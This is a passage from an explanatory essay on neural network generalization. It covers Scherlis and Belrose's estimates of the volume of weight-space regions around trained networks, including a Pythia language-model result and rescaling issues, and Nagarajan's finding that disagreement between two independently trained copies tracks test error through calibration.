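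To estimate the volume of the region around the trained weights where the network behaves similarly, researchers pick random directions, move along each one until the behaviour changes too much, and record the distance. In $N$ dimensions, a direction contributes in proportion to the $N$-th power of its distance. For a network with a million weights, a direction that extends 1% further than another counts about $10^{4{,}321}$ times as much. The few longest directions therefore account for almost all the volume, and a random sample practically always misses them.

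Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flat directions more often and correct for the oversampling. They find these directions with the gradient records that Adam already stores. The estimates are still usually too low but almost never much too high, so the larger of two estimates is normally better.

For a 31-million-weight language model from the Pythia family, the estimated probability is 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, with a tolerance of 0.01 in KL divergence. This corresponds to about 39 bits per weight, more than the usual 32 bits for storing a weight, so a code of this length would not compress the network. The true volume may be larger, however. The marginal likelihood is much larger because it adds up the probabilities of all the functions that fit the training data, wherever they lie in weight space.

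Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that overfit and generalize badly lie in smaller regions than those that generalize well, as they had predicted. They also found that a language model's volume shrinks during training, which they interpret as growing complexity. This second result counts against using volume alone as a generalization measure, because a language model's error on new text normally falls over the same period. By their account, a complete description includes both the network and its mistakes on the training data, and volume covers only the network.

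These findings address overfitting and training length, but they do not show whether volume follows the learning curve, or whether it stays constant when changing the optimizer leaves the test error unchanged.

In a scale-invariant network, if the region of similar behaviour has no dents, its exact volume is the same whether it is measured from the original weights or from weights 148 times larger. Rescaling ReLU layers against each other can change the local volume. In the two-weight network from the discussion of sharpness, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but initial weights with a typical size of 1 land near (1, 1) far more often. The local volume is much smaller around (10, 0.1), so it does not depend on the function alone.

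### Disagreement between two copies

Comparing two networks' answers doesn't require measuring their weights. In his thesis, Nagarajan trained two copies of a network on the same examples with different random seeds and found that the share of unlabelled images on which their answers differed was very close to the test error. Equal test errors don't guarantee this match, because the two networks could make the same mistakes or entirely different ones.

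Nagarajan explains the match by calibration. Suppose 90% of training runs would call an image a cat and 10% would call it a dog. Two random runs disagree on it with probability $2\times0.9\times0.1$, or 18%. If the runs are calibrated as a group, 90% of the images with this split are cats and 10% are dogs. A random run then errs on such an image with probability $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9$, which is also 18%. The same equality holds for any split among any number of classes, so the average disagreement equals the average test error.

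Disagreement between trained networks depends only on their answers, so rescaling the weights or increasing confidence without changing the answers doesn't affect it. It can also change during training. In grokking, two copies that have only memorized the training data would probably disagree on most new inputs, then agree once both have generalized. Whether disagreement still follows the error on harder data or under a different training recipe depends on whether the runs stay calibrated as a group. If every run mistakes the same blurred truck for a car, disagreement won't reveal the error, and without labels no one can check how often this happens.

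The method also requires a second training run and a supply of new, unlabelled images of the right kind. When disagreement closely matches test error, it predicts that error well, but by Nagarajan's own rule the match is not an explanation, and it does not show why either number is small.
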